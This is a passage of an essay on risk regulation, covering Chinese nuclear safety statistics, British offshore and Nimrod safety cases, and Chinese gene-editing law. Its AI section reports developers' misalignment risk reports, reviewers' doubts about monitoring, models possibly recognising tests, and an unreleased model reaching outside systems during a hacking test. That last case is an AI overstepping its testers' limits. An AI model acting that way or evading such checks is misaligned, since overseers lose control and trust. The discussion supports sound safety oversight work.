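In 2012 an article on Huanqiu likened the accident rate at a new Chinese plant to the chance of a meteorite hitting someone on the head. That comparison is less reassuring for a large fleet. If N reactors each have a core damage frequency f, run for T years and fail independently, the chance of at least one core-damage accident is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^(N × T).

A hundred reactors running for 40 years accumulate 4,000 reactor-years. If each just meets the core damage limit of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of at least one damaged core is 3.9 percent. If each just meets the large release limit of 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one large release is 0.4 percent. For reactors that meet only 10⁻⁴, the usual international target for core damage at older plants, the chance of at least one damaged core over the same period is 33 percent.

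The formula assumes that reactors fail independently, which is wrong when one event strikes several of them. Suppose the frequency for each reactor stays at 10⁻⁵ but cores always melt in threes, as at Fukushima. The chance of any accident over 40 years then falls to about 1.3 percent, but each accident melts three cores. This would look like an improvement only to a planner who considers the chance of an accident and ignores the worst case.

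Reactors built to the same design can also share a flaw. According to World Nuclear News' *China approves construction of eight more reactors* (2026), 10 Hualong One reactors are running in China and abroad and another 37 have approval, so a flaw in the design could affect dozens of reactors. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a flaw has raised the frequency of core damage to 10⁻⁴ per reactor per year across the whole fleet of a hundred. The chance of at least one core damage accident in 40 years then rises from 3.9 to 6.8 percent, and almost half of that 6.8 percent comes from the possibility of the flaw.

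### The pause and the restart

On 16 March 2011, five days after the earthquake, China's State Council stopped approving new nuclear plants and ordered safety inspections, but let existing plants keep running. According to China Daily (2012), experts in nuclear safety, seismology and oceanography spent nine months examining 41 reactors in operation or under construction, three awaiting construction, and the country's civilian research reactors and fuel facilities.

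Inspectors judged an accident like Fukushima extremely unlikely but found several weaknesses. The worst was at Qinshan, south of Shanghai, where China's first nuclear power plant had been running since 1991. The latest rules required the plant to withstand a flood reaching 10.01 metres, but its sea wall stood at 9.70 metres. The plant floor was at 5.00 metres, and the plant could cope with water no more than 1.1 metres above it. The operator raised the wall to 12.7 metres, which is 2.69 metres above the required flood level. Inspectors also found that some plants had no guidelines for managing a severe accident.

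Qinshan is a good example of what bottom-line thinking is supposed to achieve. Officials had stated the line in metres, inspectors compared the wall with it, and the operator fixed the problem before a flood came. But the inspectors made this check only because of the disaster in Japan.

The State Council approved the inspection report and a nuclear safety plan in principle at the end of May 2012. Yu Zusheng, an expert at a state nuclear company, told reporters that this half-lifted the ban, with 21 reactors still waiting to start construction. Normal construction resumed that October. Nuclear Engineering International reported that China would spend about 80 billion yuan on nuclear safety and security over three years and aimed for 58 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2020. Before Fukushima, many industry experts had suggested a target of 80 gigawatts.

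The government was stricter about inland sites. In October 2012 it said that it would approve only coastal plants until 2015, which halted projects in the Yangtze provinces of Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. An inland reactor is about as likely to melt down as a coastal one of the same design, but a radioactive release there could contaminate a river that supplies water to tens of millions of people. The restriction therefore works like a floor rule. The inland provinces have had to get their electricity from other sources, often coal.

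This caution has lasted well beyond 2015. All eight reactors that the State Council approved on 31 July 2026 are in coastal provinces, according to China Economic Review's *China approves eight new nuclear reactors* (2026). The government has otherwise moved quickly. It approved at least ten reactors every year from 2022 to 2025, according to Sputnik's *中国新核准8台核电机组，项目总投资超1700亿元* (2026), and it wants 110 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, nearly double the present level.

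China's first law devoted to nuclear safety, the Nuclear Safety Law, took effect on 1 January 2018. It covers accidents with technical, human or natural causes, makes defence in depth and independent regulation legal principles, and has a chapter on disclosure and public participation. Outsiders still can't check everything. For example, under a policy the regulator was drafting in 2022, operators would keep secret some of their analysis of how a plant would survive a deliberate airliner crash.

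The State Council called for "absolute safety in nuclear power" when it approved the eight reactors in 2026. No engineer can guarantee absolute safety, and the regulator's own targets do not require it.

### What a halt can cost

By May 2012 Japan had also shut down all its running reactors, and most stayed off for years. Utilities burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose.

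In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that Japan's halt to nuclear power after the accident raised electricity prices, so people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. In a 2019 working paper, they had estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and concluded that the halt had probably killed more people than the accident. If the rest of the country responded like those cities, the national total would be about 4,600.

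The comparison with the evacuation depends on which estimate is used. Fukushima Prefecture has since recognised more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, many of them among old people whose care the evacuation disrupted. That is more than the estimate for the 21 cities but less than the rough national figure. Expensive oil and a weaker yen also pushed up electricity prices, so the halt did not cause every increase.

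*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) also questions how much prices mattered. It examined the government's electricity-saving campaigns and found that incentives other than money explained most of the fall in use. People turned off their air conditioning because officials had asked them to, and deaths rose, especially on very hot days. Context, a news site, gives the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year between 2011 and 2015. That is nearly seven times the annual average implied by the rough national figure from the price study. The two studies cover different causes and mostly different seasons, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap shows how uncertain the toll is.

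Neither estimate measures what Japan gained from the halt, but the worldwide accident record allows a rough calculation. Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores melted in the three best-known accidents (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima), or one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, Japan's 50 remaining reactors would have had about a 5 percent chance of another melted core in four years. If the halt killed 4,600 people, such an accident would have had to kill more than about 90,000 for the halt to save lives on balance.

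This calculation is too simple to settle whether the halt was right, because an accident also forces people from their homes and ruins farms, and a plant with a sea wall known to be too low is more dangerous than the average plant. But it shows that shutting down also had a worst case, with thousands of deaths from heat and cold, mostly among older people.

Japan could have avoided some of those deaths even with the reactors off. The government could have subsidised heating for old people and told them to keep their air conditioning on, while asking factories and offices to save more electricity. China's pause carried less of this risk because it took no electricity away from anyone. The harm came later, because the country built some plants late or not at all. The 22-gigawatt gap between the two figures for 2020 represents capacity that could have generated about 160 terawatt-hours a year,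 replacing a lot of coal power and preventing the air pollution it causes.

### How much a clean record proves

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates events from 0 to 7, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that China had never had an event at Level 2 or above. The regulator's annual report for 2017, on the website of China's State Council, records none that year at the country's power plants, research reactors or fuel facilities.

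This is reassuring about ordinary operation. Small faults are common enough to reveal careless maintenance or poor training, and a plant with few of them probably does many things well. But each country rates its own events. Because workplace deaths bunched just below their ceilings, it would be unwise to rely on any rating that officials assign to themselves.

A case at the Taishan plant, in the southern province of Guangdong, shows why outsiders want to see the readings as well as the rating. In June 2021 CNN reported that Framatome, a French company that helped design the plant, had warned the American government of a leak. Framatome had also said that the Chinese regulator was raising the limits for radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown. The regulator denied this and said it had reviewed only a limit for gases in the reactor's cooling water. It said about five of more than 60,000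 fuel rods had damaged casings. The operator shut down the reactor at the end of July. Nobody outside the plant appears to have been harmed, but the public learned about the fault from a foreign news report.

For severe accidents, as for rare chemical explosions, a clean record is weak evidence. Chinese power reactors have run for roughly 700 reactor-years. If the chance of a melted core is f per reactor-year, the chance of having seen none by now is about e^(−700f):

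| True core damage frequency | Chance of no accident in 700 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93.2% |
| 1 in 4,000 (world record so far) | 83.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.7% |

A fleet ten times more dangerous than the target allows would still have had a 93 percent chance of producing the same accident-free record. Under the "rule of three" that statisticians often use, n reactor-years without an accident support 95 percent confidence only that the accident frequency is below 3/n per reactor-year, which for China is about one in 230. A fleet of 100 reactors would have to run for 3,000 years without an accident to confirm the target of one in 100,000 from experience alone.

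The case for Chinese nuclear safety therefore has to rest on engineering and supervision. Engineers can test pumps, measure walls, and study minor faults for signs of worse ones. The quality of this work depends on whether someone can overrule operators who want to keep a plant running.

### Who can say no

China's National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of the environment ministry, which does not build or run power stations, so it is separate from the energy planners and the state companies that own the plants. But they all answer to the State Council, which sets capacity goals, approves reactors, and can overrule or replace the people who run the regulator. The regulator can stop a badly run plant more easily than it can tell the State Council that the whole programme is growing too fast.

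Foreign experts provide some scrutiny. The United Nations' nuclear agency, the IAEA, reviewed China's regulation in 2000, 2004, 2010 and 2016, and sent 24 experts for another review, lasting 12 days, in July 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework* quotes the agency's praise for the government's "unequivocal support" for a strong regulator, including money and staff. A month earlier, another IAEA team spent 17 days at San'ao, a new plant on the east coast, and found its operator committed to safety (IAEA, 2025).

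These reviews are useful because the visitors know what good regulation looks like and have no stake in China's targets. But the visitors come at the government's invitation and stay only a few weeks. They are more likely to notice a missing procedure than to catch a manager who hides a fault between visits. China also takes part in peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty under which other governments question its national report. China was one of eleven countries that submitted their reports late for the 2026 meeting, according to the convention's *Summary Report* (2026).

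The 2025 reviewers' main concern was that the regulator's staff must keep pace with the industry's growth. They also encouraged improvements in the rules and guidelines for inspections and emergency preparedness. At ten approvals a year, the regulator needs many more people who can assess reactor designs and welds, and training them takes years.

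## Safety cases, from British oil platforms to AI

A nuclear regulator needs staff who can judge a designer's argument that a core will not melt. In several dangerous British industries, the law relies on this kind of argument. A company that wants to run an installation must explain in a document called a safety case why anyone should believe the installation is safe, and the regulator can refuse permission if the explanation is poor. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which argues for using the method on advanced AI, defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It lists scope, objectives, arguments and evidence as the components.

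A safety case depends as much on the system's context as on the system itself. An oil platform that was safe when it handled only oil may not be safe once its owner adds gas compression equipment, so the owner then has to make the case again.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company at a port wants to store 20 tonnes of nitrocellulose, the material that started the Tianjin fire, near cargo that could explode. The regulator will agree only if the chance of a fire reaching that cargo is below one in 100,000 a year. These figures are invented.

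| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fire will reach the explosive cargo less than once in 100,000 years |
| Argument | Three things would have to happen: the stock catches fire, the sprinklers fail, and the fire crosses an empty gap |
| Evidence | Records from similar stores (one fire in 50 years), sprinkler tests (one failure in 50), fire trials (the gap fails one time in 50) |
| Assumptions | Staff keep the stock damp and below 20 tonnes, and the three failures are unrelated |
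| Conditions that would defeat the claim | Containers parked in the gap, extra stock, or a fault that starts a fire and also stops the sprinklers |

Multiplying 0.02 by itself three times gives 0.000008, or one in 125,000, so the claim holds with a little to spare. Now suppose a reviewer discovers that the store's cooling system and its sprinkler pumps share a power supply, and that half of all fires would start during a power cut. In those fires the sprinklers are certain to fail. The annual chance becomes

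0.02 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.02) × 0.02 = 0.000204,

or about one in 4,900, which is twenty times the limit. A separate diesel pump would repair the argument.

The flaw matters even if the reviewer only suspects it. With a 5 percent chance that the pumps share a supply, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.000008 + 0.05 × 0.000204, or about one in 56,000, which is already over the limit. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when a calculation yields a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may contribute more to the risk than the calculated figure does. A good safety case therefore includes a serious search for reasons to doubt it, which engineers call defeaters. Supervisors at the store can also use the list of defeaters every day, since it includes parking a container in the gap, which is forbidden.

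### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the British North Sea, run by the American company Occidental. On 6 July 1988 the day shift took a safety valve off one of two pumps for maintenance and closed the opening with a metal plate. They didn't finish the work, and the night shift apparently never saw the paperwork about the valve's removal. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the one with the missing safety valve. Gas liquids leaked past the plate and exploded at about ten o'clock.

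That explosion need not have killed many people. The platform's firewalls could hold back a fire but not a blast, because its designers had planned it for oil and the owner added gas processing later. Someone had switched the fire pumps to manual to protect divers from the intakes, and nobody could reach the controls. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil into the shared pipeline. Twenty minutes after the first explosion, the heat burst a gas pipeline, and the platform could no longer be saved. Many of the crew waited in the living quarters for helicopters that couldn't land, and smoke caused most of the deaths. In all, 167 people died and 61 survived, mostly by getting into the sea.

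The government asked a Scottish judge, Lord Cullen, to investigate. His report of November 1990 is at least as critical of the regulation as of the valve. A government inspector had visited Piper Alpha weeks before the fire, but Cullen judged the inspection too superficial to test safety well. The rules dealt largely with particular pieces of equipment, so an inspector could check the lifeboats and extinguishers without asking what would happen if the gas pipelines burst. Managers at Occidental had discussed that danger before the disaster but thought it too unlikely to act on. The department that enforced the rules was also responsible for oil production.

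Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, which had no responsibility for oil production. Under the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, every operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, assess the risks, and show that its management could control them. From late 1995, no existing installation could lawfully operate without a safety case that HSE had accepted.

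### As low as reasonably practicable

The operators also had to show that they had reduced the risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The idea comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This test therefore favours safety more than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

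HSE places ALARP between two limits. A risk of death above about one in 1,000 a year for a worker is intolerable in all but exceptional circumstances, whatever it would cost to reduce it. Below about one in a million, HSE generally asks for nothing further. In between, the operator has to go on looking for improvements and can leave one out only if

cost > g × deaths prevented × value of preventing a death,

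where g is the factor that makes the disproportion gross.

If a gas fire on a platform has a one in 2,000 chance each year of killing 100 people, the expected toll over 20 years is one death. A blast wall that halved the risk would prevent half a death, which is worth £1 million if preventing a death is worth £2 million. A £4 million wall would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. The operator can still leave it out if g is 3, but has to build it if g is 10. HSE has never fixed a single value for g, and much of the argument between an operator and an inspector is really about which value to use. British inspectors have worked with figures from about 2 to 10, using the higher ones for more serious risks.

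ALARP fills two gaps in Xi's formula. It sets out how much a precaution may cost, and it requires a company that has already met the minimum to keep improving. The ceiling on deaths does not itself require a Chinese plant manager who has stayed below it to do more. ALARP's weakness is that a company estimates the costs and benefits of its own precautions, so it can make an expensive fire wall look unreasonable by assuming that fires are rare.

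### What happened offshore afterwards

British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since. As with reactors and chemical stores, such disasters are so rare that a period without one is weak evidence about the risk, and smaller events are more informative. On Cullen's recommendation, HSE began collecting detailed reports of oil and gas leaks, the kind of event that started the Piper Alpha fire. Serious leaks fell from well over a hundred a year in the 1990s to 61 in the year to March 2009, then rose to 85 the year after, still below the 1990s level.

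HSE also checked whether the equipment described in the safety cases still worked. Its inspectors visited nearly a hundred installations between 2004 and 2007 and found that many operators were maintaining safety-critical equipment badly, even though HSE had accepted their safety cases.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from safety cases. A separate 1989 regulation had already required operators to fit emergency shut-off valves on their pipelines, which dealt directly with what destroyed Piper Alpha. This was a plain equipment rule, the kind that safety cases were meant to improve on. Companies were also frightened and spent heavily before the 1992 regulations took effect. The American engineer Nancy Leveson looked for studies comparing safety cases with other methods of regulation and reported in 2011 that no careful ones existed. Most of what she found was opinion or advice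 on writing safety cases. She also worried that people who set out to show that a system is safe will mainly notice evidence that it is, and suggested that they try to show the opposite.

### Nimrod

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire.

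The Nimrod had a safety case that was only about a year old. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared it for the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had advised as an independent expert. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss. In his summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he calls the document "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had handed over its analysis with about 40 percent of the hazards still open and another 30 percent unclassified, and gave its customer the impression that the work was complete.

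Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had planned the work badly, rushed it and cut corners. Many of those involved also assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for three decades, although the design faults that caused the fire had been in the aircraft for most of that time. That assumption led them to treat the safety case as paperwork. In terms of the port example, they wrote the claim first and collected whatever evidence fitted it, and nobody looked hard for a defeater.

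In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) described the result as "paper safety". He complained that safety cases were too long, obscurely written and routinely outsourced, that the people who operated the equipment had too little input, and that audits checked only whether someone had followed the process. He had wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", so that authors would start from the danger. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, a consultancy's summary of the inquiry, lists the six qualities he asked for: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". In *Nimrod Review*, his statement on the government's response, Haddon-Cave (2009) said that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent authority for military airworthiness.

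Ruihai, the company whose yard exploded in Tianjin, also had safety assessments, but the firm that produced them concealed the main problems.

### The first safety cases for AI

AI developers have begun to write safety cases, mostly by choice. A developer can argue that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from doing so, or that people can trust it even without controls. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it is also the first to stop holding, because the next model may be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

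In October 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report put the risk of a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The company now issues risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it writes for itself.

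Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the closest any developer has come to publishing a full safety case. It runs to 186 pages. The part on misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) makes eight numbered claims. One is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support this second claim, based on experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the training these models received, and tests of the finished models. Each sub-claim is worded more weakly than the conclusion, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

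Several pieces of weak evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being misaligned, and that a test catches 80 percent of misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to 4.8 percent, and a clean result on a second, independent test of the same quality lowers it to 1 percent. If the second test misses exactly the same models as the first, the chance stays at 4.8 percent. Anthropic's own list of limitations says that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. This could be a common cause of failure, like the shared power supply at the port.

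METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed these arguments several times. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, assessed the eight claims. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

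If a method would probably report a low risk whether the risk was low or high, its result is hardly any evidence. In that case, the reviewers' agreement rests on the argument that the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is the safety argument that will stop holding soonest as models improve. That gives users some reassurance about these models, but much less about the next ones.

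METR had come to a similar view of Anthropic's February report on the danger of AI automating research. METR (2026) found that a survey of how staff used the model was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was low, but it agreed because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests. METR had much greater access when it reviewed the August report on the same subject. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

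These reviews are more searching than anything the Nimrod's safety case received before 2006, but much weaker than an HSE assessment. For the misalignment review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any passage, though it cut nothing. METR also can't refuse permission for anything, and a developer that disagrees with its reviewers can carry on.

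Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that reviewers can yet verify AI safety cases. She argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can check the judgement of both the company and the investigators. Cullen's experience partly supports her, because offshore engineers writing their first safety cases already understood how gas burns and how steel weakens in a fire, while AI researchers have no comparable understanding of misalignment. Still, writing down a claim and the conditions that would defeat it is a good way to discover which evidence is missing, and Cotra's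 investigators would need a list of that kind to start from.

### What a bottom line and a safety case each lack

A bottom line specifies an outcome that must not happen, and a safety case gives the reasons for believing that it won't. In Chinese workplace safety, authorities have set bottom lines without requiring companies to argue that they are meeting them. Tianjin had a ban on ammonium nitrate in the port and a minimum distance from housing, but Ruihai never had to convince a sceptical reader that it was complying with either. "Development must never cost lives" is even harder to enforce, because a company can fully agree with it without changing anything.

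A safety case has a different weakness when no outsider sets the limit on acceptable risk, because its author can choose a conclusion that the evidence will support. The author could truthfully call the risk "low" whether the chance of catastrophe was one in 1,000 or one in a million. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, and its August report records that it had updated two of them since the previous report. The changes may well have been improvements, but an outsider still has to work out whether the company met its old standard or only its new one.

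The offshore regime combined a limit set by the regulator with a safety case argued by the operator. Cullen wanted every platform to have a temporary refuge where the crew could survive long enough to escape. The people in Piper Alpha's living quarters had no such refuge. HSE's guidance then set the limit that accidents should not make the refuge unusable within its stated survival time more than once in 1,000 years. The operator could choose how to meet this limit, for example with thicker walls, fewer gas pipes or quarters on a separate platform, but had to argue that the choice would work. Once the limit was met, the operator still had to reduce the risk further where this was reasonably practicable. An operator who changed the platform substantially had to revise the case and get it accepted again.

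AI developers could copy most of this. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A bottom line for such tests could be that no model may act on any system its testers have not approved. The safety case would describe the barriers between the model and the internet, the tests of those barriers, and the assumption that engineers had listed every connection. An unexplained connection would invalidate the safety case, and the run would stop until someone outside the project had accepted a new one.

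OpenAI has since moved some way in this direction. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. Asking for the argument before training, as well as before release, makes sense when the accident happened in a laboratory. It also matches the offshore rule that the safety case comes before the operation.

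AI has no equivalent of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Britain has required safety cases for oil platforms for more than 30 years but has no law requiring them for AI. *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's arrangements, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, independent checks on safety claims, safety evidence before release and powers to halt deployment. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release if it thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees.

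## Gene editing and biosecurity after the first edited babies

In 2003, fifteen years before the first gene-edited babies were born, the Chinese health ministry's standards for fertility clinics banned changing the genes of human eggs, sperm or embryos for reproduction. Separate principles for stem cell research let scientists study embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but not implant them in a womb. These rules were good bottom lines because they were short and concrete. But they were administrative rules with no criminal penalties of their own, and they relied on clinics and universities to police themselves.

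In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point. The team targeted a gene that helps HIV enter cells, to make the children resistant to the virus, but the edits did not reproduce the natural variant that gives resistance. There was also little medical need for the edits, since clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father with HIV from passing it on.

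Investigators from Guangdong province published preliminary findings on 21 January 2019. On the same day, Xinhua reported, Xi told his seminar on major risks that China needed faster legislation on gene editing. According to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), the scientist had financed and organised the work himself. From March 2017 he recruited eight couples in which only the man had HIV. One couple dropped out, five did not conceive, and two women became pregnant. The second pregnancy produced a third edited child later in 2019.

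The investigators found that He Jiankui had other people forge the ethics approval. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so he substituted healthy people's blood tests for the volunteers'. Both safeguards depended on documents the applicant supplied, and nobody outside the project had to confirm that an ethics committee had met. Several American scientists knew of the plan and did not make it public. The experiment ran for twenty months before a journalist, and then the scientist himself, revealed it.

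In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), and gave two colleagues lighter sentences. They were convicted of practising medicine without a licence, because none of the three was a qualified doctor. A licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing would not have committed that offence.

### Five new measures

| Measure and start date | Prohibits | Licenses or reviews | Monitors | Prepares for an emergency |
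|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Law amendment, March 2021 | Implanting edited or cloned embryos | No | No | No |
| Biosecurity Law, April 2021 | Biological weapons, individuals' pathogen laboratories | Riskier research | National monitoring and alerts | Response plans and drills |
| Ethics review measures, December 2023 | No | Second expert review for seven kinds of research | Follow-up reviews, annual reports | Ethics review within 72 hours |
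| Genome editing guideline, July 2024 | Clinical research on heritable editing | Guidance for ethics committees | No | No |
| Order 818, May 2026 | Trials of banned techniques | Routine clinical use | Filing and evaluation of trials | Emergency use of treatments still in trials |

The criminal offence, the narrowest of these, applies to anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or animal, or an edited or cloned animal embryo in a person. The court had convicted He Jiankui fourteen months before the offence took effect, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* presents it as retrospective legislation that justifies jailing him. The main change was that the offence also covers licensed doctors. Serious cases carry up to three years in prison and especially serious ones three to seven, so someone who repeated He's experiment would not necessarily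 get a longer sentence than he did.

The Biosecurity Law covers far more than gene editing. The legislature first put it in the lowest of three priority classes in its five-year plan, then moved it into the annual plans for 2019 and 2020, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The legislature adopted the law in October 2020, during the pandemic.

The *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), in China Daily's official English text, classes biotechnology research as high, medium or low risk according to the harm it could do. Only registered organisations may do medium- or high-risk work, and they must get approval for the project or file it with the authorities, assess the risks and write an emergency plan. Researchers may not use a low-grade pathogen laboratory for experiments that require a high-grade one, and directors of high-grade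 laboratories must approve everyone who enters.

Several clauses cover what happens if prevention fails. Laboratories must rehearse their response to accidents, and provinces that host them must strengthen their capacity to treat infectious disease. The government must also have a procedure for tracing the source of an unexplained outbreak. These clauses are closer to Xi's formula than the embryo ban is, because they require preparation for the worst case as well as efforts to prevent it.

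Another clause in the China Daily text forbids anyone to fabricate or spread false biosecurity information, which could discourage warnings. After eight doctors in Wuhan were punished for "rumor-mongering", a doctor with an unconfirmed suspicion may well wonder how officials will interpret the clause.

### Acts and results

Implanting an edited embryo is easy to define. A prosecutor has to show that someone edited the embryo and someone implanted it, but not that the child was harmed. Everyone involved can tell beforehand whether they would break the law.

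Much dangerous biology is different. Suppose a virologist moves a gene from one bat virus into another to learn what lets such viruses infect human cells. The new virus may be too weak to survive, or it may spread more easily than either original, and the virologist does the experiment to find out. A ban on making dangerous viruses therefore gives researchers little guidance in advance. Banning all such experiments would be clear, but it would also stop research that could help people prepare for an epidemic.

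The Biosecurity Law classes research by its potential harm and requires researchers to watch for changes in the risk. Ministries issue the standards and lists, but researchers have to classify their own work, and they may underestimate the danger because they want to go ahead. A new combination of genes may also be missing from every list, a weakness the disease-reporting network had in Wuhan. The law extends its approval rule for dangerous experiments to "suspected" highly pathogenic microbes, but this helps only if somebody suspects that a microbe is highly pathogenic. Lists of known organisms will cover less of the danger as researchers design more new ones, with or without AI.

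### A second opinion

The *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, handle uncertain research by adding reviewers. They apply to companies as well as universities and hospitals. An institution doing sensitive research in medicine, the life sciences or AI must have an ethics committee of at least seven people, including some from outside the institution. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the members present.

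Seven kinds of research need a second review. Four are laboratory research that alters human eggs, sperm or early embryos, the creation of new species with major effects on health or the environment, research on animals grown from embryos containing human stem cells, and trials of brain implants. The other three concern systems that combine people with computers, algorithms that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems. For the second review, the local or industry authority convenes at least five experts who did not sit on the institution's committee, and two-thirds of them must agree. The institution then registers the project, and its committee normally checks on it at least every six months.

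This would have made He Jiankui's forgery harder, because he would have had to deceive a second panel. But he might not have applied at all. The measures leave penalties to other laws. Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, warned in 2023 that China's new rules did too little about private ventures outside conventional scientific institutions.

In July 2024 the science ministry added a guideline on germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit. The ministry called any such clinical research "irresponsible and not permitted", as translated in Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Irresponsible’: China bans clinical research on germline human gene editing* (2024). A guideline has less force than a statute, but it gives ethics committees a clear reason to refuse such studies.

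Xue and Shang (2022) examined 89 Chinese laws, rules, guidelines and official opinions issued since 1985 and found 28 that dealt with medical biotechnology, not counting these last two. However, the list of seven leaves out somatic editing, which changes cells that a patient doesn't pass on to children.

### A death in Shanghai

In March 2025 a medical team at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai infused trillions of modified viruses into the spinal fluid of a six-year-old girl with a rare condition that slowed her development. The viruses carried a base editor, a tool that changes a single letter of DNA, towards her brain cells. Seven days later she died of a severe immune reaction. *A couple paid more than $800,000 for a gene-editing therapy* (Borrell, 2026) made her death public in July 2026. Zilong Qiu, the neuroscientist who led the trial, had published the animal research in *Nature* earlier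 that year without mentioning her death.

This time the ethics approval was genuine, not forged. Chinese rules let doctors at major hospitals test some new therapies after a local review, without permission from the national drug regulator. The hospital's committee approved the trial despite insufficient toxicology and safety evidence, according to the official findings reported in The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026). The researchers had failed to flag warning signs in primates, and the consent form did not highlight the risk of death. The investigators found no fabricated data.

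In November 2026 the authorities dismissed two researchers and barred them from government science projects for five years. Others lost their posts or received warnings. But a local health authority had known about the death much earlier. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* (2026) quotes *Science* as reporting that the hospital had paid that authority a "modest fine", while the lead researcher faced no public sanction. The heavier penalties followed the press reports, and by then two other deaths had come to light in trials of therapies developed by the companies HuidaGene and RiboX.

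### Order 818

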